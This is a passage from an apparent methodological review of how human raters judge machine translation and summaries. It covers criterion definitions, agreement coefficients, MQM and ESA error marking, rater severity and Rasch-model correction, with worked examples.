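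Papers still often give little more than the name of a criterion. Mei and colleagues found that 98% of the papers they read named what people had rated, but only about half included the instructions. In the rest, a reader who sees a score for "relevance" cannot find out what the raters understood by it. Both figures are generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however brief. Only a quarter of the papers justified their criteria by referring to earlier work.

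### What clear definitions achieve

The strongest numbers in favour of careful criteria come from Zhang and colleagues' RubricBench, which contains 1,147 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, and people had already judged which was better. The researchers chose difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was at least 50% longer than the better one. For each request, people wrote a checklist of two to ten yes-or-no questions, each covering one requirement. They wrote the questions before seeing the answers so that they could not fit them to an answer they liked.

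Two raters judged a random sample of 100 pairs. They picked the right answer 92% of the time with human-written checklists and 61% of the time with checklists written by Google's Gemini model. Guessing would have given 50%. When Gemini was the judge, its accuracy was 83% with the human-written checklists and 54% with the Gemini-written ones.

These percentages measure how often the raters matched the earlier decision, not how often they agreed with each other, and only two people took part. Vague wording does not seem to explain the difference. When Zhang and colleagues had another model grade a sample of the rules for strictness, it put 12.8% of the generated rules in the strictest category, compared with 7.7% of the human ones. Clear definitions help raters apply a criterion but don't ensure that it is the right one, and the generated checklists often had clear questions about the wrong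 things. For example, one request was for a program that would convert every possible database query from one format to another, which is not feasible. The human checklist required the answer to admit this. The generated checklist required particular software tools that nobody had asked for, and so favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

Song and colleagues show how much agreement can vary between definitions in one study. Three of the researchers marked errors in 240 texts that four systems had produced from the same 60 inputs. They marked a statement as an "incorrect fact" if it contradicted the data, and a passage as "misleading" if it was likely to give a wrong impression, even if it was not strictly false. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For the average number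 of errors per system, alpha was .81 for incorrect facts and −.07 for misleading passages. For the number of errors in each text, which is harder to agree on, alpha was .55 for incorrect facts and .03 for misleading passages.

Song and colleagues attribute the low agreement on misleading passages to the subjectivity of the category. The definition may also contribute, because it leaves open which readers a passage must be likely to mislead, and how likely. Their example is the phrase "used to be a popular Indian television actor", written from data that gave only a woman's date of birth and occupation. One rater may think "used to be" implies she is dead, while another may hardly notice it. Two language models given the same definitions also differed much more on misleading passages than on incorrect facts. One found 35 misleading passages in the 240 texts and the other found 95, whereas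 their counts of incorrect facts were 284 and 371. Misleading passages were also rare, which by itself can lower alpha, because raters have few real differences between texts to agree on.

A possible fix is to have the rater write down a question that can be answered from the data and that a reader of the text would get wrong. The phrase "used to be" fails this test because the data do not show whether she still acts, so it would belong in another of the study's categories, for claims that nobody can check against the data.

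Detailed definitions do not guarantee agreement. In the Persian study, five graduate students, all native speakers, rated 200 short texts from 1 to 3 on six criteria. They first had a joint calibration session, and every score had a written description. Modarres and colleagues report an intraclass correlation for the average of the five raters. This is the share of the variance in those averages that comes from real differences between the texts. The Spearman–Brown formula can be used in reverse to estimate the figure for a single rater.

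| Criterion | What a 3 requires | Average of five raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | An unexpected combination of words, with no cliché | .395 | .12 |
| Attractiveness | Harmony of sound, sentence length and imagery | .399 | .12 |
| Emotion | An unmistakable and strong emotion | .415 | .12 |
| Creativity overall | A novel, surprising and meaningful whole | .489 | .16 |
| Fluency | Three or more ideas | .491 | .16 |
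| Elaboration | Precise details that appeal to several senses | .557 | .20 |

At most one-fifth of the variance in one rater's scores therefore reflected agreement among the raters about how the texts differed. Some of the definitions have the faults described above. For example, a 2 for originality means a "minor twist on common phrase" that is "slightly fresh". But fluency is defined almost as a count, and the raters agreed on it no better than on overall creativity. Perhaps they relied on their general impression instead of counting. The texts may also have been too similar for a three-point scale to separate them, since many were only one sentence long.

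Raters disagree somewhat even on factual questions. Mei and colleagues refined their list of questions over four rounds, and most of the questions asked whether a paper reported something. After three weeks of training, their assistants matched the lead researchers' answers to the yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of .51. These figures are rough because they come from only five papers.

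### When raters really do disagree

In *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) studied ratings of machine-generated questions and concluded that people differ in their judgements of language for reasons that no instructions can remove. They warned that researchers who try to maximise agreement may end up rewarding output that is less like human language. Raters can also agree on a scale that measures the wrong thing. If raters scoring intelligibility were told to "Give short sentences a high score", they would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would not measure intelligibility.

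According to Mei and colleagues' summary, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that an agreement figure can mix real differences of opinion with the effects of unclear instructions or labels. A low alpha does not distinguish between them, and they need different remedies. Researchers should rewrite unclear wording. But if raters have different, reasonable opinions, rewriting may only force them to hide the difference, so researchers should report the range of scores as well as the average.

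Raters can disagree on a subjective criterion because they interpret the scale differently or because they judge the text differently. The two raters of the sentence about the committee's budget decision differed only over the meaning of "somewhat", though they seemed to differ in taste. In contrast, two raters may agree that originality means avoiding clichés but still disagree about whether a lyric in which the sea goes home at night is original, because one has heard the image in many songs and the other has never heard it. No definition of originality will remove that difference in experience.

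### Rewriting the definition and rating again

Researchers can separate the two causes, at least roughly, by rewriting the definition, having raters score the same items again, and measuring how much disagreement remains. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) comes close to this test. Two experts rated 30 reviews of scientific papers using guidelines from an earlier study, and their agreement on overall quality was only .46. They then wrote new guidelines, which they refined by rating the same reviews and discussing ambiguities. A third person, trained on the new guidelines, also rated the reviews. For three of the new criteria (stance, objectivity and readability), the average agreement between pairs of raters was .97.

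The two figures are not directly comparable. The .97 comes from a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, and it covers single criteria rather than overall quality. The two experts had also already discussed these reviews, so they may have remembered their decisions.

In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Agreement (alpha) rose from .018 on the first set of items to .454 on the third as the guidelines became stricter, for example by requiring raters to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. But each set contained different items, and the raters had more practice by the third, so the stricter guidelines may explain only part of the rise.

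*MindTailor* (2026) rewrote its scale after five raters agreed poorly, and added an example for each point. It then took the 40% of items with the widest spread of scores and, in most cases, had only the raters furthest from the middle score them again. Rescoring this way would tend to raise agreement even if the new wording made no difference, because an extreme score is more likely to move towards the middle than away from it. The final intraclass correlation of .645 is therefore weak evidence that the new definitions improved agreement.

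Raters can change their scores considerably when they rate the same text again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts. Their scores had correlated very weakly the first time, but their second scores correlated at .678. Each rater's second scores matched the other rater's second scores better than their own first ones.

Raters may also come to share an understanding that the written guidelines don't capture. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes raters who resolved their disagreements through discussion and revised the guidelines as a result. A new rater who joined in the third round found stigma in 67% of the items, while the two returning raters found it in 30% and 25%. The new rater's agreement with each of them was barely above chance. The new rater may have had too little training, but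 the guidelines alone were not enough to produce the same judgements.

A fair test therefore needs new raters who took no part in the rewriting. The researcher assigns them at random to the old or the new wording, and both groups score the same items, twice, some weeks apart. Scoring everything twice matters because raters do not fully agree with themselves. Suppose that a rater's score for an item is made up of the item's general quality, that rater's lasting opinion of the item, and a passing error that changes from one occasion to the next. Let *V* be the variance of the lasting opinions and *N* the variance of the passing errors. Then, on average:

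- the squared difference between two raters' scores for the same item is 2(*V* + *N*);
- the squared difference between one rater's two scores for the same item is 2*N*.

Suppose the squared difference between raters averages 2.6 with the old wording and 1.6 with the new, while the squared difference between two scores from the same rater averages 1.0 with both. Then *N* is 0.5 with both wordings and *V* falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so the new wording has removed more than half of the lasting disagreement.

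The remaining 0.3 may reflect real differences of judgement or ambiguities that the researcher missed. It also includes any tendency of some raters to score lower than others. Raters' written reasons help to separate these causes. The MiraMind psychiatrists had to give a reason for every score below the maximum, and a researcher can use such notes to check whether two raters read the definition the same way. If one rater of the museum summary writes "nothing in it is false" and another writes "free entry is missing", the definition needs another revision. If both write that they judged only what the summary said and their scores still differ, revising the definition again is unlikely to help.

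## Choosing the form of judgement and the raters

Some disagreement remains even when a scale is carefully worded, partly because of the kind of judgement raters have to make and partly because of who the raters are. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of judgement that the WMT contest has tried. In 2006 and 2007, raters scored translations for adequacy and fluency. From 2008 they ranked translations of the same text, which took less effort and led to better agreement. WMT switched to a single score from 0 to 100 in 2017 and added fuller descriptions to that scale in 2022. By 2025, raters were marking the errors in a translation before they scored it.

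### Described points or a score out of 100

Describing the points on a scale gives a score the same meaning for every rater who follows the descriptions, but a short scale hides small differences. A rater who finds one translation slightly better than another may have to give both a 4, but could give them 72 and 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people rated fluency more consistently on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one. Without descriptions, though, one rater's 70 may be another's 85, and it takes many raters to average out such differences. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), ratings from 0 to 100 are reliable when each translation has at least 15 scores.

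Neither kind of scale records why a translation lost points. In WMT's 2023 English–German translations, specialists who marked errors found none in 31% of the segments (sentences or short passages), but raters who scored from 0 to 100 gave a 100 to only 5%. These raters may have seen faults that the specialists missed, or they may avoid the top of a scale, and we can't tell which from their scores.

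### Marking errors

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters highlight each error, put it in a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and grade it as major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a penalty. In the version that Freitag and colleagues designed, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled for raters to identify individual errors gets 25 points, which is also the maximum because raters mark at most five errors per segment.

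Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. Raters highlight errors and grade them as major or minor without choosing a category, then score the segment themselves from 0 to 100. In the version of the instructions printed in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, October 2026), a score of 95 or more is for a perfect translation, 67 to 94 is for one that keeps the core meaning with minor mistakes, 6 to 66 is for one that has major errors or loses significant parts of the meaning, and 5 or less is for nonsense.

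Suppose the original is Spanish: "La clínica cierra a las ocho entre semana. Los pacientes deben traer la carta de su médico." This means that the clinic closes at eight on weekdays and that patients must bring the letter from their doctor. A system produces "The clinic closes at six on weekdays. Patients must to bring the letter from their doctor", with no full stop at the end. An MQM rater might mark it like this:

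| Error | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "six" for "eight" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "must to bring" | Grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

An ESA rater would highlight the same three places and then choose a score, which should be 66 or below because one error is major. A rater who thinks most of the message survives might give 60. Another, who imagines patients staying away at seven in the evening when the clinic is open, might give 25. In MQM these two raters would produce the same penalty of 6.1, because the formula sets the weight of the wrong closing time. But MQM scores are very sensitive to the severity a rater assigns. A rater who called the wrong time a minor error would produce a penalty of 2.1, about a third as large.

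The formula also ignores length. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues point out that repeating a text and its translation doubles the penalty, although the translation is no worse. Freitag and colleagues tested penalties from 1 to 10 for a major error and kept 5 because it ranked systems stably while still telling them apart. That is a good reason for choosing a weight in a contest, but it doesn't show that readers mind one wrong closing time as much as five clumsy phrases.

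In ESA, the error marks mainly make raters look closely before they score. As *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* notes, researchers compare systems by the direct scores, not the marked errors. To test whether this was the better choice, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues had two groups use ESA on English–German translations by 12 systems and one human translator, and compared the results with MQM marks that specialists had made for WMT. The direct scores matched the specialists' judgements of single segments better than scores calculated from the ESA marks did, although all the correlations were low (.17 to .25).

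For ranking whole systems, ESA did as well as a new round of MQM. Each put 95% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the WMT specialists had. ESA was also faster, typically taking 34 seconds a segment against 49 for MQM. To test attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. MQM raters marked the nonsense in 76% of cases and ESA raters in 56%, but ESA raters gave the damaged version a worse score than the original in 86% of cases, against 78% for MQM raters. Some ESA raters evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking it. ESA therefore suits a researcher who wants to know which system is better, while MQM suits one who wants a list of errors to fix.

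ESA's advantage in consistency is less clear. When the same people repeated the task two months later, ESA raters agreed better with their earlier scores by one measure of correlation (.40 against .19), but MQM raters did by another that considers only the order of the scores (.21 against .15). The MQM raters were also inconsistent in marking individual errors. Their new marks overlapped the old ones in only 29% of cases, and in 12% they also had the same severity and main category.

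### How often raters mark the same errors

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao measured how well human raters agree when using MQM and ESA across many languages. For MQM, they had two professional annotators mark each segment in translations of multi-paragraph web texts, covering 70 language pairs. They also used public WMT data, with MQM marks for two language pairs and ESA scores for 14.

Agreement on MQM scores was well below an alpha of .667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, in the WMT data and in nearly all of the 70 language pairs. The exceptions were translations into English from Russian, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Agreement was lowest when neither language was English, and it was close to zero or negative for English to Hindi and English to Thai. ESA scores also fell short of .667 for nearly all language pairs and types of text. The MQM and ESA figures come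 from different texts and raters, so they don't show which method produces better agreement.

The researchers also checked whether two raters marked the same places, using F1, which is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks both raters made. If one rater marks 10 awkward phrases, another marks 12, and 2 match, F1 is 4/22, or .18. In the WMT data, F1 was .51 for errors of any kind. When a match also required the same category, F1 was .37 for mistranslation, .19 for awkwardness and .00 for register, meaning the wrong level of formality.

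Rare errors do not always produce a low F1 between raters. Suppose a set of texts contains *N* errors of one kind, and each of two raters notices any given error with probability *p*, independently of the other. Each rater then marks about *Np* errors, and both mark about *Np*² of them, so F1 is about *p* whether the errors are common or rare. Rarity lowers F1 when raters also mark things that are not errors. If each rater notices half the errors and adds 10 false marks that the other does not share, F1 is about .42 with 100 errors and .10 with five.

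The figure for awkwardness is probably low because the category is partly a matter of taste. It covers inappropriate style in a translation that is accurate and grammatical, whereas a rater can check an omission against the original. Rarity can't explain the low figure, because only mistranslation was more common, and omissions had an F1 of .36 despite being less common than awkward phrases. Freitag and colleagues also found that, of six people who marked English–German translations, one used the awkwardness category heavily and another hardly at all.

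Disagreement over register is harder to explain, but it seems to come more from the definition than from rarity. Raters know what a correct date looks like, but they may differ over how formal a web page should be. Raters seldom marked register errors, but garbled characters were rarer still and reached .28. In the 70 language pairs, wrongly formatted dates, times and currencies were also rarer than register errors, and their F1 was between .22 and .25, compared with .05 for register. This evidence isn't firm, because a few marks can change the figure for a rare category, and currencies reached only .04 in the WMT data. Rarity may still matter, since the instructions do give a fairly concrete example of a register error, pronouns that are too informal.

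### Comparing two translations and marking them again

Raters may also miss errors, and showing them two translations of the same text can help. Song, Riley and colleagues had professional translators judge the same Chinese–English and English–German translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged a given translation in all three ways.

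| Agreement between raters (alpha) | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking one translation at a time | .22 | .23 |
| Marking two side by side | .25 | .36 |
| Choosing the better one | .24 | .24 |

The gains in agreement were modest, but marking became much more consistent. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, raters marked both instances 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English–German the figures were 45% and 79%. Marking one translation at a time can therefore make one system look worse than another only because a rater missed the same mistake in the other's output. Part of the improvement may be due to practice, because the raters marked the translations singly in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024.

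Choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, and it produced nearly the same ranking of systems. But it doesn't show whether the better translation is any good, and the number of comparisons grows quickly as systems are added. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so Song, Riley and colleagues tested only five pairs for each language. Raters who only chose also judged more pairs equal, 16% to 19% compared with about 7% when they marked errors one translation at a time.

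Another way to catch missed errors is to have someone revise the marks. In Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), *MQM Re-Annotation*, professional translators revised marks made by themselves, a colleague or a program, without knowing whose they were. They deleted about 10% of their own marks and 21% to 25% of a colleague's. They also added new errors to their own work, equal to 30% to 41% of the number they had first marked. Much of the disagreement between raters must therefore come from errors that one of them overlooked. Revision also improved agreement between people who had not seen each other's marks. Two raters working from scratch put a pair of English–German translations in the same order, counting ties, 57% of the time, and this rose to 66% when both sets of marks had been revised. For Chinese–English it rose from 53% to 57%.

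Raters may trust the marks they are given too readily. Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to words that nobody had marked, and raters left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One rater kept 79%. Researchers who use this method should also plant some false marks to find such raters. Starting from a program's marks took raters 2% to 12% less time than starting from nothing. It still improved agreement with the revised human marks, although human raters had originally found 2.7 times as many errors as the programs.

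### Professionals, bilinguals and crowdworkers

The best-known comparison of professional and untrained raters, by Freitag and colleagues, is from an earlier period of machine translation. Crowdworkers and professional translators rated translations from WMT's 2020 contest on the same described scale from 0 to 6. For English–German, the professionals' average scores for ten sets of translations ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, and the three human translations scored highest. The crowdworkers' averages ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, and they rated two machine systems above one of the human translations. That translation was a deliberately free paraphrase, which suggests that the crowdworkers preferred wording close to the original.

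For Chinese–English, the crowdworkers' averages all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, and a machine came first. Each professional segment had three ratings and each crowd segment one, but this can't explain the narrow range, because more crowdworkers would have made the averages steadier without spreading them out. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study in 11 languages in which crowdworkers also scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. One explanation is that people who aren't professional translators miss subtle faults. Today's systems are much better than those of 2020, so a panel that doesn't rank human translations first is no longer necessarily wrong.

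In newer comparisons, the benefit of expertise depends on the task. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues had eight bilingual speakers and ten translators use ESA on the same texts. The two groups' scores correlated about equally with the WMT specialists' MQM scores, at .23 and .25. But the translators marked 1.00 errors a segment and the bilinguals 0.45, while the specialists had marked 3.37. Bilinguals may therefore be good enough for ranking systems, but a researcher who needs a full list of errors should pay for specialists. The bilinguals and translators came from different suppliers, so expertise may not be the only difference between them, as with Carroll's students and his readers of Russian.

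For summaries, the choice of raters mattered more. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed SummEval's scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. It estimated the quality of each summary separately from the human scores and from the scores of seven language models. The rank correlation between the two estimates was .41 with all eight human raters and .69 with only the experts.

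### Training raters and watching how they work

Training teaches raters what the scale means, usually with examples and practice. In calibration, raters score the same items, compare their scores with one another's or with agreed scores, and discuss the differences. One session isn't enough for a long project, because a rater can become harsher or more lenient over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns. A researcher can detect this by mixing a few items with known scores into each day's work.

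Organisations that run large examinations routinely train their raters, and this seems to work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, cite research that found few large differences in harshness among these raters. They contrast these raters with the temporary workers who label data for AI companies, who are often fewer, less trained and less motivated, so one unusual rater can affect the results more.

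However, experienced raters don't rate every criterion equally reliably. Jieun Lee developed described scales for interpreting, with criteria for accuracy, target-language quality and delivery. In a pilot study, *Toward more reliable assessment of interpreting performance*, nine professional interpreters rated five performances, and the results suggested that such scales might improve reliability. In *Rating scales for interpreting performance assessment*, Lee (2008) then had experienced and novice interpreters rate five students who interpreted a speech in sections while the speaker paused. In both groups, the reliability of a single rater was high for accuracy but not for language quality or delivery.

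Rating is difficult partly because raters have a lot to attend to at once. Han, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Raters' scoring process in assessment of interpreting*, tracked the eyes of 35 interpreting teachers and students as they scored 12 recordings of students interpreting from English into Chinese. The screen showed the original speech, the audio player and a scale with columns for completeness, fluency and language quality. Before scoring, the raters watched a six-minute video about the scale and practised on one recording.

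The raters looked at the speech more often and for longer than at the scale, and those who looked more at one tended to look less at the other. Within the scale, they spent the most time on completeness and looked least often at the column for language quality. They may have considered completeness important, but it was also the first of the three columns, so they may just have read from left to right. A researcher could test this by varying the column order between raters.

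Interviews showed how raters saved effort. Some settled on a provisional score after the first section of a recording, some compared a student with the previous one instead of with the descriptions, and some stopped following very poor performances closely. One stopped consulting the scale as they gained experience, and another felt uneasy about giving students low scores. The raters were still reliable, with a single-rater intraclass correlation above .80 in every group and on every criterion, except for .74 on language quality among students new to the scale. But the researchers had chosen recordings of clearly high, medium and low quality, which are easier to tell apart than the output of several good systems.

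### Severity and halo

Some raters consistently score lower or higher than others, and these differences in severity can be larger than the differences between systems. Among the six people who marked Chinese–English translations for Freitag and colleagues, the average penalty ranged from 3.50 for the most lenient to 6.27 for the harshest. That gap of 2.77 points is larger than the 1.60 points between the best human translation and the best machine translation. The ranking was still fair because each rater judged all ten versions of every document they received, so a harsh rater lowered every system's score. If the harshest rater had marked only the human translations and the most lenient only the machine ones, the machines could have ranked higher.

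Correlations don't show whether one rater is harsher than another. If one rater gives five texts 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and another gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, their scores correlate perfectly although they differ by two points on every text. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that when 12 language models marked Portuguese school essays out of 1,000, their correlations with human scores were all between .47 and .56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. On a set of English essays, the spread among 11 models was 15% to 33% of the scoring range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The spread among 11 raters will tend to be larger than the difference between two, but after allowing for this, the models' severity was still 8 to 15 times as variable as the humans'.

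Halo is the effect of one general impression on the scores for every criterion. A rater who likes an interpreter's calm voice might also score the interpretation as more complete than it was. Halo is hard to detect because good interpretations are often both fluent and complete, so scores that rise and fall together may be correct. Researchers can check whether the scores still rise and fall together once real differences in overall quality are removed, or test for halo directly by comparing scores for the same words recorded in a pleasant voice and a hesitant one.

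Separating the judgements in time, as Carroll did with his two scales, should reduce the halo effect. Sunkavalli found that scoring each criterion in a separate request halved the halo in language models' scores, though people may react differently because they remember the text. Assigning each criterion to different raters costs more but prevents one person's impression from affecting all the scores.

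### Correcting scores for severity

Where raters can't all judge everything, researchers can estimate how severe each one is and adjust the scores. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989:

ln(*P*<sub>k</sub> / *P*<sub>k−1</sub>) = *Q* − *S* − *D* − *H*<sub>k</sub>

*P*<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a rater gives the score *k*, and *P*<sub>k−1</sub> the probability of the score just below it. *Q* is the quality of the output and *S* the severity of the rater. *D* is the difficulty of the criterion, since it may be harder to score well on style than on spelling. *H*<sub>k</sub> is the threshold between the two scores. The left side is the log-odds of the higher score. When it is 0, the two scores are equally likely, and when it is 2, the higher one is about 7.4 times as likely.

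Suppose Ana and Ben score translations from 1 to 3 on one criterion, with *D* = 0, a threshold of −1 between scores 1 and 2, and a threshold of 1 between 2 and 3. They first score the same set of translations of average quality (*Q* = 0). Ana's scores average 2.4 and Ben's 1.6, which correspond in the model to a severity of −1 for Ana and 1 for Ben. For Ana, the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and those of a 3 over a 2 are 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. She gives a 1 about 6% of the time and a 2 or a 3 about 47% of the time each, which averages 2.4. The same calculation for Ben gives 1.6.

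Ana then scores only system A and Ben only system B. For simplicity, suppose that the translations within each system are equally good.

| System | Rater | Average score | *Q* − *S* | *S* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | 2.4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | Ben | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

System B is better, although system A has the higher average. A rater with a severity of 0 would have given B an average of 2.4 and A an average of 2.0.

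The correction depends on the shared translations. Without them, Ana's high scores could mean that she is lenient or that system A is good, and we could not calculate which. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend that three to five people rate each output and that the sets of items they rate overlap. A cruder method is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by the spread of those scores. If Ana rates only system A, this removes the effect of the system's quality along with that of her leniency, so the method works only when raters have received equally good material.

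Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to summaries of news articles, which 15 trained raters had scored from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people and various language models. T5 had the highest plain average among the language models. After the Rasch correction, two models trained on human preferences ranked above both T5 and the human summaries. One rater was unusually harsh and tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

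This shows that a correction can change a ranking, but the new ranking is hard to trust. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, and severity alone should not have reordered the systems much. The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately, because a version with all the systems could not be estimated. Separate fits have no common zero point unless someone sets one. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

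The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026), so it treats a careless rater and a careful one alike if they are equally severe. Newer versions relax this assumption but need more data. The standard model gives each rater a single severity value, which will be wrong for part of a project if the rater's severity changes.

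The thresholds can reveal a fault in the scale itself. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer questions about hateful comments, mostly on five-point scales. For the questions about violence, dehumanisation and genocide, the thresholds were out of order. If the threshold between 2 and 3 is higher than the one between 3 and 4, then 3 is never the most likely answer, and the scale has fewer useful points than it appears to have. The models still agreed well on the violence question, with an alpha of .76. Human raters had had similar trouble with the genocide question, and the creators of the data had reduced it to two answers.

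Fitting a Rasch model also doesn't show whether raters are judging the right quality. Cong and colleagues fitted one to all eight SummEval raters together and found a reliability of .86 for separating good summaries from bad ones, even though the experts' and crowdworkers' scores for the same summaries were almost unrelated. Adjusting for each rater's harshness does not resolve a disagreement between two groups about which summaries are good.

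## Calculating agreement and interpreting the result

Researchers usually summarize agreement between raters in a single coefficient, such as the alphas and kappas in many of the studies above. The coefficient depends on how consistent the raters were, but also on how much the items differed in quality, how many items there were and which formula the researcher chose. Two panels that disagree by the same amounts can therefore get very different coefficients.

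### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same score. It is easy to understand, but raters can reach a high figure without judging anything. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives the example of blacking out sensitive parts of documents, where most words need no redaction, so someone who marked nothing would agree with a careful rater on nearly every word.

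Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

*P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two raters agree. *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each used every category at the same rate but without looking at the items. In Mei and colleagues' study, the assistants agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of items, but kappa was only .51 because chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement. Their agreement therefore exceeded chance by roughly 20 of a possible 39 percentage points.

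Kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort items into categories, and Fleiss's kappa does the same for larger panels. Plain kappa is a poor choice for a rating scale because it treats ratings of 3 and 4 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 9. Weighted versions give partial credit for ratings that are close.

Krippendorff's alpha compares two kinds of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

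*D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between scores that different raters gave the same item. *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data, whichever items and raters they come from. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement between two scores. For categories, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For scores with equal steps between them, it is the squared difference, which gives the interval version of alpha. An ordinal version uses ranks. As *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores.

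The intraclass correlation, which appeared above with the Persian texts, divides the variance from real differences between the items by the total variance:

ICC = σ²<sub>items</sub> / (σ²<sub>items</sub> + σ²<sub>error</sub>)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores and comes in several versions. If one rater scores every item exactly two points below another, the absolute-agreement versions count the gap as error and the consistency versions ignore it. Consistency is enough when every rater scores every system. Krippendorff's alpha with the interval metric always counts the gap as disagreement.

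| Measure | Data it suits | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, alongside a measure that corrects for chance | Two, or an average over pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, or ordered scores if weighted | Two |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered scores or numbers, even with gaps in the data | Two or more |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more |

### The same disagreements, two results

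Suppose two raters score two sets of five translated sentences from 1 to 9.

| Sentence | Set A | Set B | Squared difference in both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 1 |

On each row, the raters disagree by the same amount in both sets, so *D*<sub>o</sub> is 3/5, or .60, and percent agreement is 40% for both.

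To get *D*<sub>e</sub>, take all ten scores in a set and compare every score with every other, which makes 45 pairs. In set B there are five 5s and five 6s. A 5 meets a 6 in 25 of the pairs, with a squared difference of 1, and the other 20 pairs have no difference, so *D*<sub>e</sub> is 25/45, or .56. In set A the scores run from 1 to 6, the squared differences add up to 265, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is 265/45, or 5.89. The results are:

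- Set A: α = 1 − .60/5.89 = .90
- Set B: α = 1 − .60/.56 = −.08

Agreement on set A would pass any usual standard, while agreement on set B was slightly lower than chance would predict. The raters were equally careful with both sets. The difference comes from restricted range, meaning that the sentences in set B are so alike that a one-point disagreement between raters is as large as any difference between the sentences.

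The low alpha means researchers can't use the scores for set B to tell which of its sentences is best. But they can still use them to judge whether a system's output is generally worth a 5 or a 6, because the raters answered that question as precisely for set B as for set A.

In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people used a 0 to 10 scale to score explanations that three language models had written about German factual claims. Alpha for the coherence of the models' justifications was −.043, yet the raters' scores differed by only 0.46 points on average, and 92% of the pairs were within one point. The researchers had averaged each rater's scores over the three models before calculating alpha. This probably narrowed the range of scores further, because a good and a bad justification of the same claim would partly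 cancel out.

They concluded that the scores varied too little, which is plausible, but the same figures could come from two raters who gave nearly everything an 8 or a 9 out of habit. Mixing in a few texts of known poor quality would separate the two explanations, since careful raters would score them low. Researchers should then leave those texts out when calculating alpha for the real material, because including them would raise it.

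### One rater or the average of several

As with the SummEval crowdworkers, the coefficient for one rater can be far below the one for the panel's average. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha for a single rater's grades from 0 to 4 was .571, while the intraclass correlation for panel averages was .802. The two figures are consistent, since the Spearman–Brown formula turns .571 into .80 for three raters. Only the panel figure meets the usual standard, although both describe the same ratings.

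The reliability figure a study reports should match how it uses the scores. If each output gets one rating, readers need the single-rater figure, even if several raters scored a small sample to test reliability. If all conclusions rest on averages of three ratings, readers need the figure for three-rater averages.

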